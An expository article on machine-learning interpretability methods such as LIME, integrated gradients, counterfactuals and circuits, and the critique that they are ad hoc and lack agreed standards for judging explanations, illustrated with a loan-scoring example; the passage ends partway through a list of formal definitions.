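# Ad hoc interpretability methods and the lack of agreed standards for judging explanations

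## What interpretability methods do, and the complaint against them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out how or why a trained model produces its outputs. An interpretability method is any procedure that provides such information. An explanation is what the method's user receives, such as a rule, a set of weights, a similar past case, or a description of how part of the model works. Researchers have published hundreds of these methods, and since about 2016 some researchers have complained that new methods keep appearing without any agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

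### Trained models and black boxes

A model here is a function from the description of a case to an output. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applications. Each application is a row of features (age, job, income, the amount requested), and the output is "grant" or "deny". The bank collects past applications and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit these records, so nobody at the bank writes the rule that connects features to outputs. In symbols, the procedure takes *n* past cases with *m* features each, plus their *n* known outcomes, and returns a predictor *b*, where *b(x)* is the decision on applicant *x*. The model's accuracy is the share of past cases kept out of training that *b* gets right.

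Nobody ever needs to understand *b*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple units ("neurons") that pass numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Developers design the training process but almost never know what mechanisms it produces.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, apply the term "black box" both to models whose owners keep the internals secret and to models whose internals anyone may inspect but no one can understand. Publishing the internals would solve the first problem but not the second, which is harder.

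Not all lending models are opaque. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a technical report in which the American credit-scoring company FICO gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. This type of model adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability.

### What people want from looking inside

Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when accuracy on test cases leaves out something they care about. A bank wants correct predictions, but it also has to obey the law, and nobody knows how to write "lawful" as a number for the training procedure to maximise. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018) notes that US lenders must show that their decisions do not discriminate and must be able to give reasons when they turn someone down. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation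 gives people some claim to an account of the logic behind automated decisions, though legal scholars dispute how far that claim extends.

Practitioners themselves rank regulation low among their reasons for wanting explanations. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers, and 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, 58.8% enhancing trust, 52.9% debugging, and only 8.8% compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply.

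Debugging and finding bias deserve separate treatment because in both, an explanation can be right or wrong about a fact. Increased trust does not show that an explanation is right, since a person may trust a model more after reading a false explanation.

"Bias" has two senses. The first, social bias, occurs when a model relies on race, gender, religion or similar traits, or performs unequally across groups defined by them. Leaving these traits out of the data does not prevent it. Guidotti and colleagues describe how St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants in the 1970s and 1980s with a program that had no entry for ethnicity. The program used surnames and places of birth as substitutes, and it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities.

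A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that a model relies on but that does not hold where the model is deployed. Suppose the bank's records come from years of rising house prices, when people with large mortgages rarely defaulted. The model may treat a large mortgage as a good sign and keep doing so after prices fall. Testing the model on held-out records from the same years would not reveal the problem.

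Debugging usually means tracing a known error to the data, the code or the training. For example, the loan model might keep refusing well-paid applicants from one branch. The branch may have entered monthly incomes where the others entered yearly ones, a script may misread an empty field, or the training set may have held too few applicants of that kind. If an explanation attributed each refusal to a low income, the engineer would check the income column first.

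Some of this work needs no view of the inside. To test for what statisticians call statistical parity, the bank compares the rates at which two groups get a favourable classification:

P(*b(x)* = grant | group A) = P(*b(x)* = grant | group B)

A model's outputs are enough to detect an inequality, but they don't show where it comes from. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) therefore pairs fairness tests with an interpretability technique for finding the variables responsible.

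### The main families of methods

One imaginary loan applicant can illustrate most of these methods. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks for a loan of 10,000, which the model refuses.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For this loan applicant, some made-up scores might be −0.5 for having no job, −0.3 for age, −0.2 for the amount and 0 for the car. If the input is a photograph, the scores apply to pixels and form a heat map called a saliency map.

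A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one and interpreted in its place. The rule-based method just mentioned, LORE, generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, runs the black box on each, and fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to the results. The real applicant's path through the tree gives the explanation: age 25 or under, no job, amount above 5,000, therefore deny. LIME, a similar but better-known method, fits a weighted sum instead of a tree. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. Fidelity doesn't measure how well the black box predicts who repays, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a bad model.

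Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In LORE's example, the bank would have granted the loan to someone over 25 who wanted no more than 5,000, or to someone with a clerk's job and a car. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a simpler example, in which an applicant earning £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

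Readers can easily take such statements to mean more than they do. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she needs $14,000. She plans to earn more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But by then her age and income will have changed along with her balance, and if the model is complex, the original explanation doesn't guarantee that the new combination will pass.

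A counterfactual can also point to social bias. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes a hypothetical mortgage applicant, Nora, whom the system would have accepted if she were not Latina. The paper then disputes that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's ethnicity while keeping everything else about her the same.

Explanation by example presents past cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. In a neural network, two applicants can count as similar if they produce nearly the same activations. Our 22-year-old would see the files of a few earlier applicants, most of them presumably refused.

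The methods so far mostly relate inputs to outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal components and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour, and much of the recent work concerns language models, which are networks trained on text. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. If the bank had a language model read the whole application file, letters included, one circuit might pick out the sentence about unemployment and pass that information on to the decision. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) describes a similar study of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. The researchers gave it customer complaints, asked whether each was an example of a fair-lending violation, and traced which internal parts pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no".

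Single neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network meant to avoid this problem. It is trained to reconstruct the activations of the larger network being studied while keeping only a few of its many units active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will then correspond to one concept, such as "unemployed".

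A steering vector is a direction in a model's activation space. Researchers add or subtract it while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents as interpretability researchers, uses steering to distinguish units that only activate alongside a concept from units that influence what the model writes.

In all of these families, an explanation can be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as one refusal, while a global explanation concerns the whole model. A surrogate tree is local if it is fitted around one applicant, and global if it is meant to imitate the bank's model on every possible applicant. Local surrogates can be simpler because the boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be fairly straight near one applicant even when it is very complicated overall. LORE and LIME both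 assume that it is.

Lipton drew the other distinction, between transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if people can understand how it works. A post-hoc explanation is drawn from a finished model and may be useful without showing how the model works inside. The difference has practical consequences in lending. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) warns that when a lender produces reasons for a refusal afterwards, they can differ from the model's actual calculation. It proposes a scoring model simple enough to read directly. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what the output depends on. Lipton did not regard his division as absolute, and mechanistic methods do not fit neatly on either side of it. Like post-hoc methods, they start from a finished model, but they aim to explain how it works.

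### The complaint in four premises

The refused applicant now has a list of scores, a rule, two possible changes to her circumstances, a few other people's files and, if the bank employs mechanistic interpretability researchers, a diagram of the model's components. All of these are called explanations. Which is best, and what would "best" mean?

Zachary Lipton raised the difficulty in 2016, when he was a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, in a paper for a workshop on human interpretability. Riccardo Guidotti and his colleagues, at the University of Pisa and a Pisan institute of Italy's National Research Council, came to it in 2018 after reviewing several dozen methods. The complaint that has grown from their texts has four premises:

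1. Researchers build most interpretability methods for a particular problem, type of model and type of data.
2. Each method therefore carries its own notion of what an explanation is.
3. With different notions in use, there is no shared criterion for a good explanation.
4. Without a shared criterion, success in one case gives little reason to expect success in the next.

Critics call such methods ad hoc. The term sometimes means that a method is designed for one problem, model type or data type, and sometimes that its design doesn't follow from a stated objective. A method can be ad hoc in either sense but not the other.

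Premises 1 and 2 appear almost word for word in the abstract of the Pisa survey. Both texts support premise 3. Guidotti and colleagues found no agreement on what an explanation is, and Lipton found none on what "interpretability" means. Neither text argues for premise 4 at length, though it is the premise a bank would care about. If feature attribution has exposed a bias in the bank's personal-loan model, the bank would want to know whether to rely on the same method for mortgages.

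The steps between the premises can also be challenged. Methods built for different problems could still share one idea of explanation, and the Pisa survey lists a smaller group of general-purpose methods that work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. Different notions of explanation might still be judged by a common test, such as whether an engineer finds the bug sooner. A method's record over many models could justify some confidence in the next case even without an agreed definition.

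Lipton's paper and the Pisa survey also predate a shift in the research. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which models are trained on cases with known outcomes, and every black box in the Pisa survey is a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model sort 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, accounted for 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability for 19% and feature attribution for 18% (a paper could count under more than one heading). The complaint persists in the newer research. Moshkovitz and colleagues still find no consensus on what constitutes an explanation, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still attributes the difficulty of evaluation to ill-defined tasks.

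Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. Some of that research has its own criterion. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition can at least be tested, but they also admit that their field has no satisfactory formal definition of a "feature", which is what sparse autoencoders are supposed to find.

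## Why most methods are built for one case

Critics who call an interpretability method ad hoc may mean that it was made for one problem, model or data type, or that it lacks a stated objective. They may also suspect that its makers adjusted it until the explanation of a chosen example looked right. Being made for one case does not make a method worse, but a method adjusted to agree with its makers' guesses is useless in any setting.

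LIME, integrated gradients and circuits differ in which of these faults they have.

### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain single outputs of any classifier, and it needs nothing from the model except the chance to run it on new inputs. Suppose a bank's model *f* reads the letter attached to a loan application and returns a probability of default. To explain the output for one letter *x*, LIME takes these steps:

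1. It represents the letter as a list of ones, *x′*, with one entry for each distinct word.
2. It creates *N* altered letters by deleting words at random. Each altered letter *z* has its own list *z′*, with a 0 for every deleted word.
3. It runs the model on each altered letter and records *f(z)*.
4. It weights each altered letter by its closeness to the original.
5. It picks *K* words using Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and then fits a weighted sum *g* of those *K* words by least squares.

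The *K* fitted weights are the explanation. The neighbourhood weight in step 4 is

π_x(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *D* is some measure of distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. An altered letter at distance 0.5 counts for 0.78 if σ is 1, but for only 0.018 if σ is 0.25. The whole procedure approximates a solution to

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ], with *L* = Σ π_x(*z*) (*f(z)* − *g(z′)*)²

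Here *G* is the family of simple models LIME can choose from, *L* is the weighted squared error, and Ω is a complexity penalty that is infinite for any sum with more than *K* words. LIME searches for the short weighted sum that best matches the model's output near this letter.

LIME isn't case-specific and has a stated objective, but that objective depends on what counts as "near". Moshkovitz and colleagues use LIME as their example of a method with free parameters that have no stated meaning. A user must choose a neighbourhood, but nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation that choice is supposed to control. They raise the same objection to sparse autoencoders, whose users must choose how many units can be active at once.

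### One feature, two opposite explanations

A constructed example shows how much can depend on the neighbourhood. Let *z* be the change in an applicant's income over the past year, in units of £10,000, and let the model's risk score be *f(z)* = *z*², so that large changes in either direction count as risky. Our applicant's income rose by £5,000, so *z* = 0.5. Did the rise increase or lower her risk score?

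If we spread sample points evenly between *a* and *b* and fit a straight line to *z*² by least squares, the slope of the line is *a* + *b*. The slope is +1 on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, so the explanation is that the feature raises the score. The slope is −1 on the interval from −3 to 2, so the explanation is that the feature lowers it. Both fits are correct, and they differ because the curve rises near 0.5 but falls over most of the wider interval, from 9 at *z* = −3 to 0 at *z* = 0.

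LIME's width parameter moves the answer between these two. In the table below, the sample points are still evenly spread from −3 to 2, and the neighbourhood weight is centred on 0.5.

| Width σ | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.00 |
| 1 | +0.81 |
| 1.8 | about 0 |
| 3 | −0.62 |
| no weighting | −1.00 |

At a width of about 1.8, the explanation would be that the change in income made no difference.

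The flip happens because the sample points don't lie symmetrically around the applicant. The same is true of the software most people use for tables, whose default settings Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The program cuts each feature's range into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To make an artificial applicant, it picks a bin at random from anywhere in the range for every feature, then draws a value inside that bin. It weights each artificial applicant only by how many of its features fall outside the original applicant's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a coefficient can cancel out at certain widths, as it does in the table. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes how an unlucky width can therefore remove a feature from the explanation even when it is important to the prediction.

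The explanation also depends on the choice of bins. With four bins on our evenly spread data, the applicant falls in the one from −0.5 to 0.75, where scores average about 0.15, compared with about 3.06 across the other three. The program would therefore report that being in this bin lowers her score by roughly 3. That is a sensible comparison with people elsewhere in the range, but an engineer could easily read it as a prediction of what would happen if her income rose a little more. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that other versions of LIME make the bins differently for each case, or don't use bins at all.

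Using the smallest width for LIME, on the grounds that its explanations are supposed to be local, works for a smooth curve like *z*² but fails for a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output is a series of flat steps. At a small enough width, the output is flat around nearly every point, and all the coefficients go to zero.

Width also matters much less for some models than for others. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that a larger width barely changed the explanations for linear models, as one would expect, since a straight line has the same slope everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for linear models, tabular LIME gives coefficients proportional to the true ones and gives unused features a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, however, they found artefacts that could mislead a user, so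 LIME is more dependable on linear models, which need less explaining.

Sampling noise is a lesser problem than the choice of width, because taking more samples can remove the noise but can't show which width is right. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the random sampling around the input among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, and two runs can disagree. But Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with enough samples, the coefficients converge to values that can be calculated in advance.

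Ribeiro and colleagues report setting LIME's parameters by cross-validation, which scores each setting on data held back from fitting, so there is no sign that they tuned it by eye to suit an example. The risk of such tuning is greater among later users. In the practitioner survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26.5% of respondents said it was unclear how to choose their method's parameters, and 14.7% had not tested whether their explanations were correct but assumed they were because they matched expectations. An engineer in both positions can try different kernel widths in LIME until its explanation matches her expectations, without any warning in the output.

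### Integrated gradients and circuits

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a deep neural network's output to its input features. According to Guidotti and colleagues, two axioms guided the design. Sensitivity requires that a feature get a non-zero score if changing it alone from a reference value changes the output. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores, even if they are implemented differently.

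The method starts from a reference input, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way it adds up the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For feature *i*, input *x* and baseline *x⁰*, the score is

IG_i(*x*) = (*x*_i − *x⁰*_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x⁰* + α(*x* − *x⁰*)) / ∂*x*_i dα

This design follows from stated requirements much more closely than LIME's does. It is also more case-specific, because it needs a model with usable gradients and a user who can access them. A random forest's output changes in steps, so the gradients the method adds up are zero almost everywhere.

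The axioms still leave some choices open, including the baseline. In our example, integrated gradients gives the applicant's change in income a score of 0.25 with a baseline of 0 and −8.75 with a baseline of −3. The sign has flipped again, but this time a user can say why, because the baseline, unlike LIME's width, can be understood as the person the applicant is compared with. Her rise in income made her slightly riskier than someone whose income stayed the same, but she is much safer than someone who lost £30,000.

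A circuit is the most case-specific of the three. The researchers who traced how GPT-2 Small decides whether a customer complaint describes a fair-lending violation studied one task in one model. They could use their tools on another model, but the components they found are specific to GPT-2 Small and may not be the ones it uses for a different task. The search for a circuit can still have an objective, since a researcher can set out to find the parts that carry out a particular computation and check the answer by switching them off. The risk is that researchers tune the circuit to an example through their choice of task and test sentences, because if they keep looking they will probably find some on which it looks tidy.

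### How common is case-by-case design?

Guidotti and colleagues complained in 2018 of "many ad-hoc scattered results" and the lack of a systematic classification, so they sorted methods by the problem each addresses (such as imitating a whole model or accounting for a single output), the form of the explanation (which they call the "explanator"), the type of black box, and the type of data. They used eight kinds of explanator, from decision trees to displays of neuron activity.

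Their summary table, which gives a rough measure of specialisation, lists 42 methods for explaining or inspecting an existing black box. Of these, 12 apply to any type of model, while the other 30 were each presented for one type, such as neural networks or tree ensembles. Only three of the 42, including LIME, accept any model and any kind of data.

Those figures somewhat overstate how specialised the methods are, because a method may work on more models than it is advertised for. Trepan, published in 1996, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network. It only needs to feed the network inputs and record the outputs, so it would work just as well on any other model. Guidotti and colleagues call such methods generalisable, and several of the 30 qualify. A method that measures distances between the trees in a random forest does not qualify, because a neural network contains no trees.

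The clearest cases of specialisation involve deep networks. Guidotti and colleagues judged the saliency methods for these networks to be tied to that type of model, and often to a particular kind of network. One method requires changes to the network's architecture, and its successor requires access to intermediate layers. They also described a leftover group of inspection methods, including tools that display neuron activations while a network processes a video, as "not generalizable", meaning that they can't be used on another type of model. LIME can run on any model, but that doesn't guarantee good explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that it could never explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because LIME greys out patches of the image and the sepia is in all of them.

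There is less evidence that researchers tune methods to their examples. Guidotti and colleagues describe one family of saliency methods as making arbitrary technical choices that lead to "aesthetically pleasing, heuristic explanations". Lipton (2017), in the short symposium paper *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that an attractive picture is sometimes the only proof offered that a model is interpretable. Researchers may have adjusted a method until the picture looked good, but neither remark shows that they did, and published papers seldom describe discarded versions.

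Lipton's main criticism is that researchers don't ask what purpose an interpretation serves, and so never ask whether any method could serve it. He gives the example of automated lending, where the people affected might want proof that the decision-maker understands what a loan is. No interpretability method could provide that proof for a supervised learning model, because the model has no such understanding. Lipton adds that machine-learning researchers constantly mention doctors who won't accept unexplained predictions, but few have asked the doctors what they do want.

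### Two surveys from 2026

Guidotti and colleagues covered work up to about 2018. The best evidence on more recent practice comes from the two surveys by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

The 617 papers in the literature survey came from a search of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR abstracts for four words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discarded papers that were not mainly about explaining models, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the rest. According to its answers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% contained a formal definition of interpretability or explainability, and 11% reported a study with human users, while 56% reported tests of faithfulness.

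Gemini recorded what papers claim and did not assess whether the claims are true. To check its reliability, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched Gemini's on 88%. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The main pattern was consistent across the conferences, though, with 75% to 80% of papers at each proposing new methods. A smaller check found that most papers from a computer-vision conference (77%) and a language-processing conference (66%) also proposed new methods, and that formal definitions were even rarer.

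Two features of the study's design weaken the conclusion that interpretability has unusually weak foundations. First, the study has no comparison group. Machine-learning conferences exist largely to publish new methods, so readers can't tell whether 77% is high without figures for another area, such as image classification. Second, the sample is broader than the critique. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods, but by Gemini's count, half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable from the start, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation.

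The figure for definitions also needs careful interpretation, because Gemini checked for a mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability itself. A paper could state exactly what its method computes and still get a "no".

The practitioner survey drew 43 replies. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine from people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. The remaining 34 respondents reported 40 distinct methods across six classes. Even the 24 who had used feature attribution reported 16 different techniques between them.

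Only 29.4% of respondents cited rigorous research and testing as a reason for choosing their method, while 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose. Yet most said the method had helped, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately.

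The sample was small, self-selected and mostly from academia (70.6%), so the results are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The respondents' satisfaction is also hard to interpret. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. But it would be rash to dismiss the 26 of 34 respondents who were satisfied for these reasons. Someone can learn something useful from an explanation, such as that a column in the data has the wrong units, without having a general way to grade explanations.

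### Where the variety comes from

Some of the variety is justified, because people need different things from an explanation. Guidotti and colleagues point out that someone facing an imminent disaster needs an explanation they can grasp immediately, whereas a loan officer may have time for a long and thorough one, and that experts may prefer a larger model to a simpler one. Methods also have to suit different kinds of data. A person can understand a table column headed "income" but not a single pixel, so a method for photographs must first group pixels into patches, a step that a method for tables can skip.

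Limited access to the model also restricts which methods can be used. A bank that rents its scoring model from a supplier may only be able to submit applications and read the results. It could use LIME, but not integrated gradients or circuit analysis. An auditor may have only a file of past decisions and no way to request new ones, which would rule out LIME as well. Guidotti and colleagues mentioned this last situation but left it out of their survey because they found too little work on it.

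Academic habits also partly explain why most methods are built for one case. Guidotti and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly wanted to describe how black boxes work, while data-mining researchers wanted to explain decisions, even without understanding the system behind them. Lipton blames incentives. He wrote that careers depend on technical work, and that conferences would publish an algorithm that claimed to be interpretable but not a paper examining what the claim meant. This has changed a little since 2017. ICML now publishes position papers, including one by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who still find it necessary to ask reviewers to treat the formulation of a problem as a contribution in its own right.

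Having many methods is not a problem if different kinds of data, such as pixels and incomes, need different methods. But if researchers keep producing methods because a new one gets published and a careful comparison of old ones does not, many of the 16 feature-attribution techniques in the survey may serve the same purpose, and users have little evidence for choosing among them.

### Is ad hoc work a problem?

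The simplest defence of methods built for one case is that specific tools suit specific jobs, and this is a sound answer to the complaint that they are case-specific. An engineer debugging a random forest loses nothing if her method can't also explain a neural network. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that the variety of methods in their survey may reflect real differences between tasks. They also present counterfactual explanations as a model of good practice. These explanations aim to find the smallest change that would alter a prediction, an aim that is precise enough to test and can be adapted to different users. The researchers object to methods that have no clear aim, and they say explicitly that they don't want research on new methods to stop.

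Another defence is that foundational work could take years, while a rough method might help someone this month. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that shared principles would save more effort in the long run by helping people avoid dead ends, but their only evidence for this prediction is the confusion they describe. A related worry is that many current methods are too flawed to be worth building a theory around. Their reply to this is better. They argue that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and could instead be clear goals and tests for methods that nobody has invented yet.

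One defence of ad hoc methods is that deep learning developed in a similar way. Researchers found its architectures and training algorithms by trial and error, and theory still lags behind practice. Interpretability researchers may likewise come to agree on principles after many ad hoc attempts.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think this unlikely because interpretability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had. In deep learning, predictive performance improved and benchmarks converged, so researchers could discard what failed without knowing why. They argue that more ad hoc interpretability methods will probably add to the confusion.

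Their reply points out that the historical analogy needs some way of telling better attempts from worse ones. But interpretability may not have to do without one. Explanations usually lack the human labels that make an image classifier easy to score, but a researcher can create a known answer by planting a bug in a model, then count how many engineers find it with each method. Trial and error could then work for debugging much as it did for deep learning, even if nobody agreed on what an explanation is.

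## What counts as an explanation

Researchers define "explanation" differently largely because they are answering different questions. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what she could change, while the bank's engineer wants to know how the model produced its output. An account that satisfies one may be useless to the other, even if it is true.

### One refusal explained five ways

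Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant this score:

score = 50 + 40 × (has a job) + 20 × (is over 25) + 10 × (has a car) − 4 × (amount in thousands)

A condition in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and the model grants the loan if the score is at least 30. Our 22-year-old with no job and no car, who wants 10,000, scores 50 − 40 = 10. Suppose the model is a neural network with two internal units. The first adds the points for job, age and car, and the second multiplies the amount by 4. The output is 50 plus the first unit minus the second.

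All five explanations below are true of this made-up model.

| Form | Explanation of the refusal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model refuses everyone aged 25 or under who has no job and wants more than 7,500. | Who else would the model refuse on these grounds? |
| Weights | Compared with an employed car owner over 25 who wants 5,000, she loses 40 points for having no job, 20 for her age, 20 for the amount and 10 for having no car. | How much did each fact about her count? |
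| Counterfactual | The model would have granted her a loan of 5,000. | What change would have reversed the decision? |
| Past case | The model refused a 24-year-old with no job and no car who wanted 9,000. | Whom has the model treated the same way? |
| Internal mechanism | The first unit was at 0 and the second at 40, so the output was 50 + 0 − 40 = 10. | How did the model calculate the score? |

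The weights and the counterfactual suggest different remedies. Her largest penalty is for having no job, so she might conclude from the weights that she should look for work, and a job would raise her score to 50. She would learn from the counterfactual that she can have 5,000 today. The better advice depends on how much money she needs and how soon, and the model has no information about either.

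The rule is easy to misread as advice. If she asks for exactly 7,500, the rule no longer applies to her, but her score is only 20 and the model still refuses. A rule of this kind gives conditions under which refusal is certain, but an applicant who doesn't meet them may still be refused.

The mechanism is of little use to her, but the engineer can see from it that age enters the score through the same unit as employment. If the bank decides to stop using age, the engineer can cut the connection between age and that unit.

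None of the five explains why people repay loans. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works. The 40 points show that the model favours people with jobs, but not that having a job makes anyone more likely to repay.

### Five reasons for wanting an explanation

Lipton found that papers on interpretability pursued five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

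Trust in a model can mean confidence that it is accurate, in which case a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and an explanation adds nothing. Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model that assesses loan applications fails only on those that human loan officers also misjudge, the bank loses nothing by letting it decide.

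Those interested in causality hope to use a model to form hypotheses about what causes what. Supervised learning finds only associations, so researchers need a separate experiment to test each hypothesis.

Transferability concerns whether a model will keep working when circumstances change, including changes caused by its own use. Lipton's example is credit scoring. If someone who owes 2,000 gets her credit limit raised from 4,000 to 8,000 without borrowing more, she goes from using half her limit to using a quarter of it. Her credit score may rise, although she is no better able to repay.

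An explanation is informative if it helps a person make their own decision. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own.

In discussing fairness, Lipton says a decision is contestable only if its explanation contains claims that could be false and there is some way to change the decision if those claims prove false.

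These aims can conflict. An applicant needs detail to contest a refusal, but she can use the same detail to game the model. If our applicant registers her brother's car in her own name, she gains 10 points and can borrow 7,500 instead of 5,000. When applicants do this, the score predicts repayment less accurately.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation concerns how an explanation relates to the model. He divides transparency into three kinds.

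A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the loan model above. Lipton notes that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A decision tree twenty tests deep can have over a million endpoints, though each applicant goes through only twenty tests.

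A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model, which adds up weighted features, can seem intuitive but still mislead. His example is flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes.

Suppose, for example, that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had a flu vaccine. Among the old, 10% of vaccinated people and 20% of unvaccinated people catch flu, while among the young the figures are 1% and 2%. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But 8.2% of all vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.6% of unvaccinated people, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model that predicts flu without using age would give vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine raised the risk.

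Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on data they haven't seen, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton also lists four kinds of post-hoc explanation:

- Text explanations are often the work of a second model. Lipton describes one that learned to imitate the explanations human players gave for their moves in a game. Its sentences could be plausible without describing how the playing system chose its moves.
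- Visualisations show what a network has learned. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture to strengthen the activity of certain units, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the network had trained on many photographs of animals.
- Local explanations include saliency maps. Lipton cautions that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- Explanations by example work like the case studies that doctors refer to in support of a treatment.

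Human decision-makers have none of the three kinds of transparency and can offer only post-hoc explanations. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead, citing reports that attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Developers who optimise explanations to satisfy the people who receive them may produce similarly plausible falsehoods, on purpose or by accident.

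Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But a person can simulate our two-unit network by hand in a few seconds and could not do the same for a linear model with 10,000 features. Linear models may also need elaborate hand-made features to match a network's accuracy, and those features can be hard to interpret. This happened in an earlier study by Lipton and his co-authors, where linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks, which process sequences, only when they were no longer decomposable.

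Lipton is right that whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which kind of transparency is meant. His case on decomposability is weaker, because his definition covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs. A network that works on raw data may have readable inputs, but its thousands or millions of parameters usually have no intuitive meaning. Lipton also grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason for it.

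### Four problems with formal definitions

Guidotti and colleagues started from the problem a method is supposed to solve. In their notation, *b* is the black box, *D* is a dataset of cases with their outcomes, *x* is a single case, and *c* is a predictor that people can comprehend. They define four problems:

1. To explain a model, find a method *f* with *f(b, D)* = *c*_g, where *c*_g is a comprehensible global predictor that imitates *b*. There must also be a function ε_g that derives a set of explanations *E* from it, so that ε_g(*c*_g) = *E*.
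2. To explain an outcome, find a method *f* with *f(b, D)* = *c*_l, where *c*_l is a comprehensible local predictor, and a function ε_l that gives an explanation *e* of the output for *x*, so that ε_l(*b*, *c*_l, *x*) = *e*.
3. To inspect a black box, find a method *f* with *f(b, D)* = *v*, where *v* is a visual representation of how *b* behaves.
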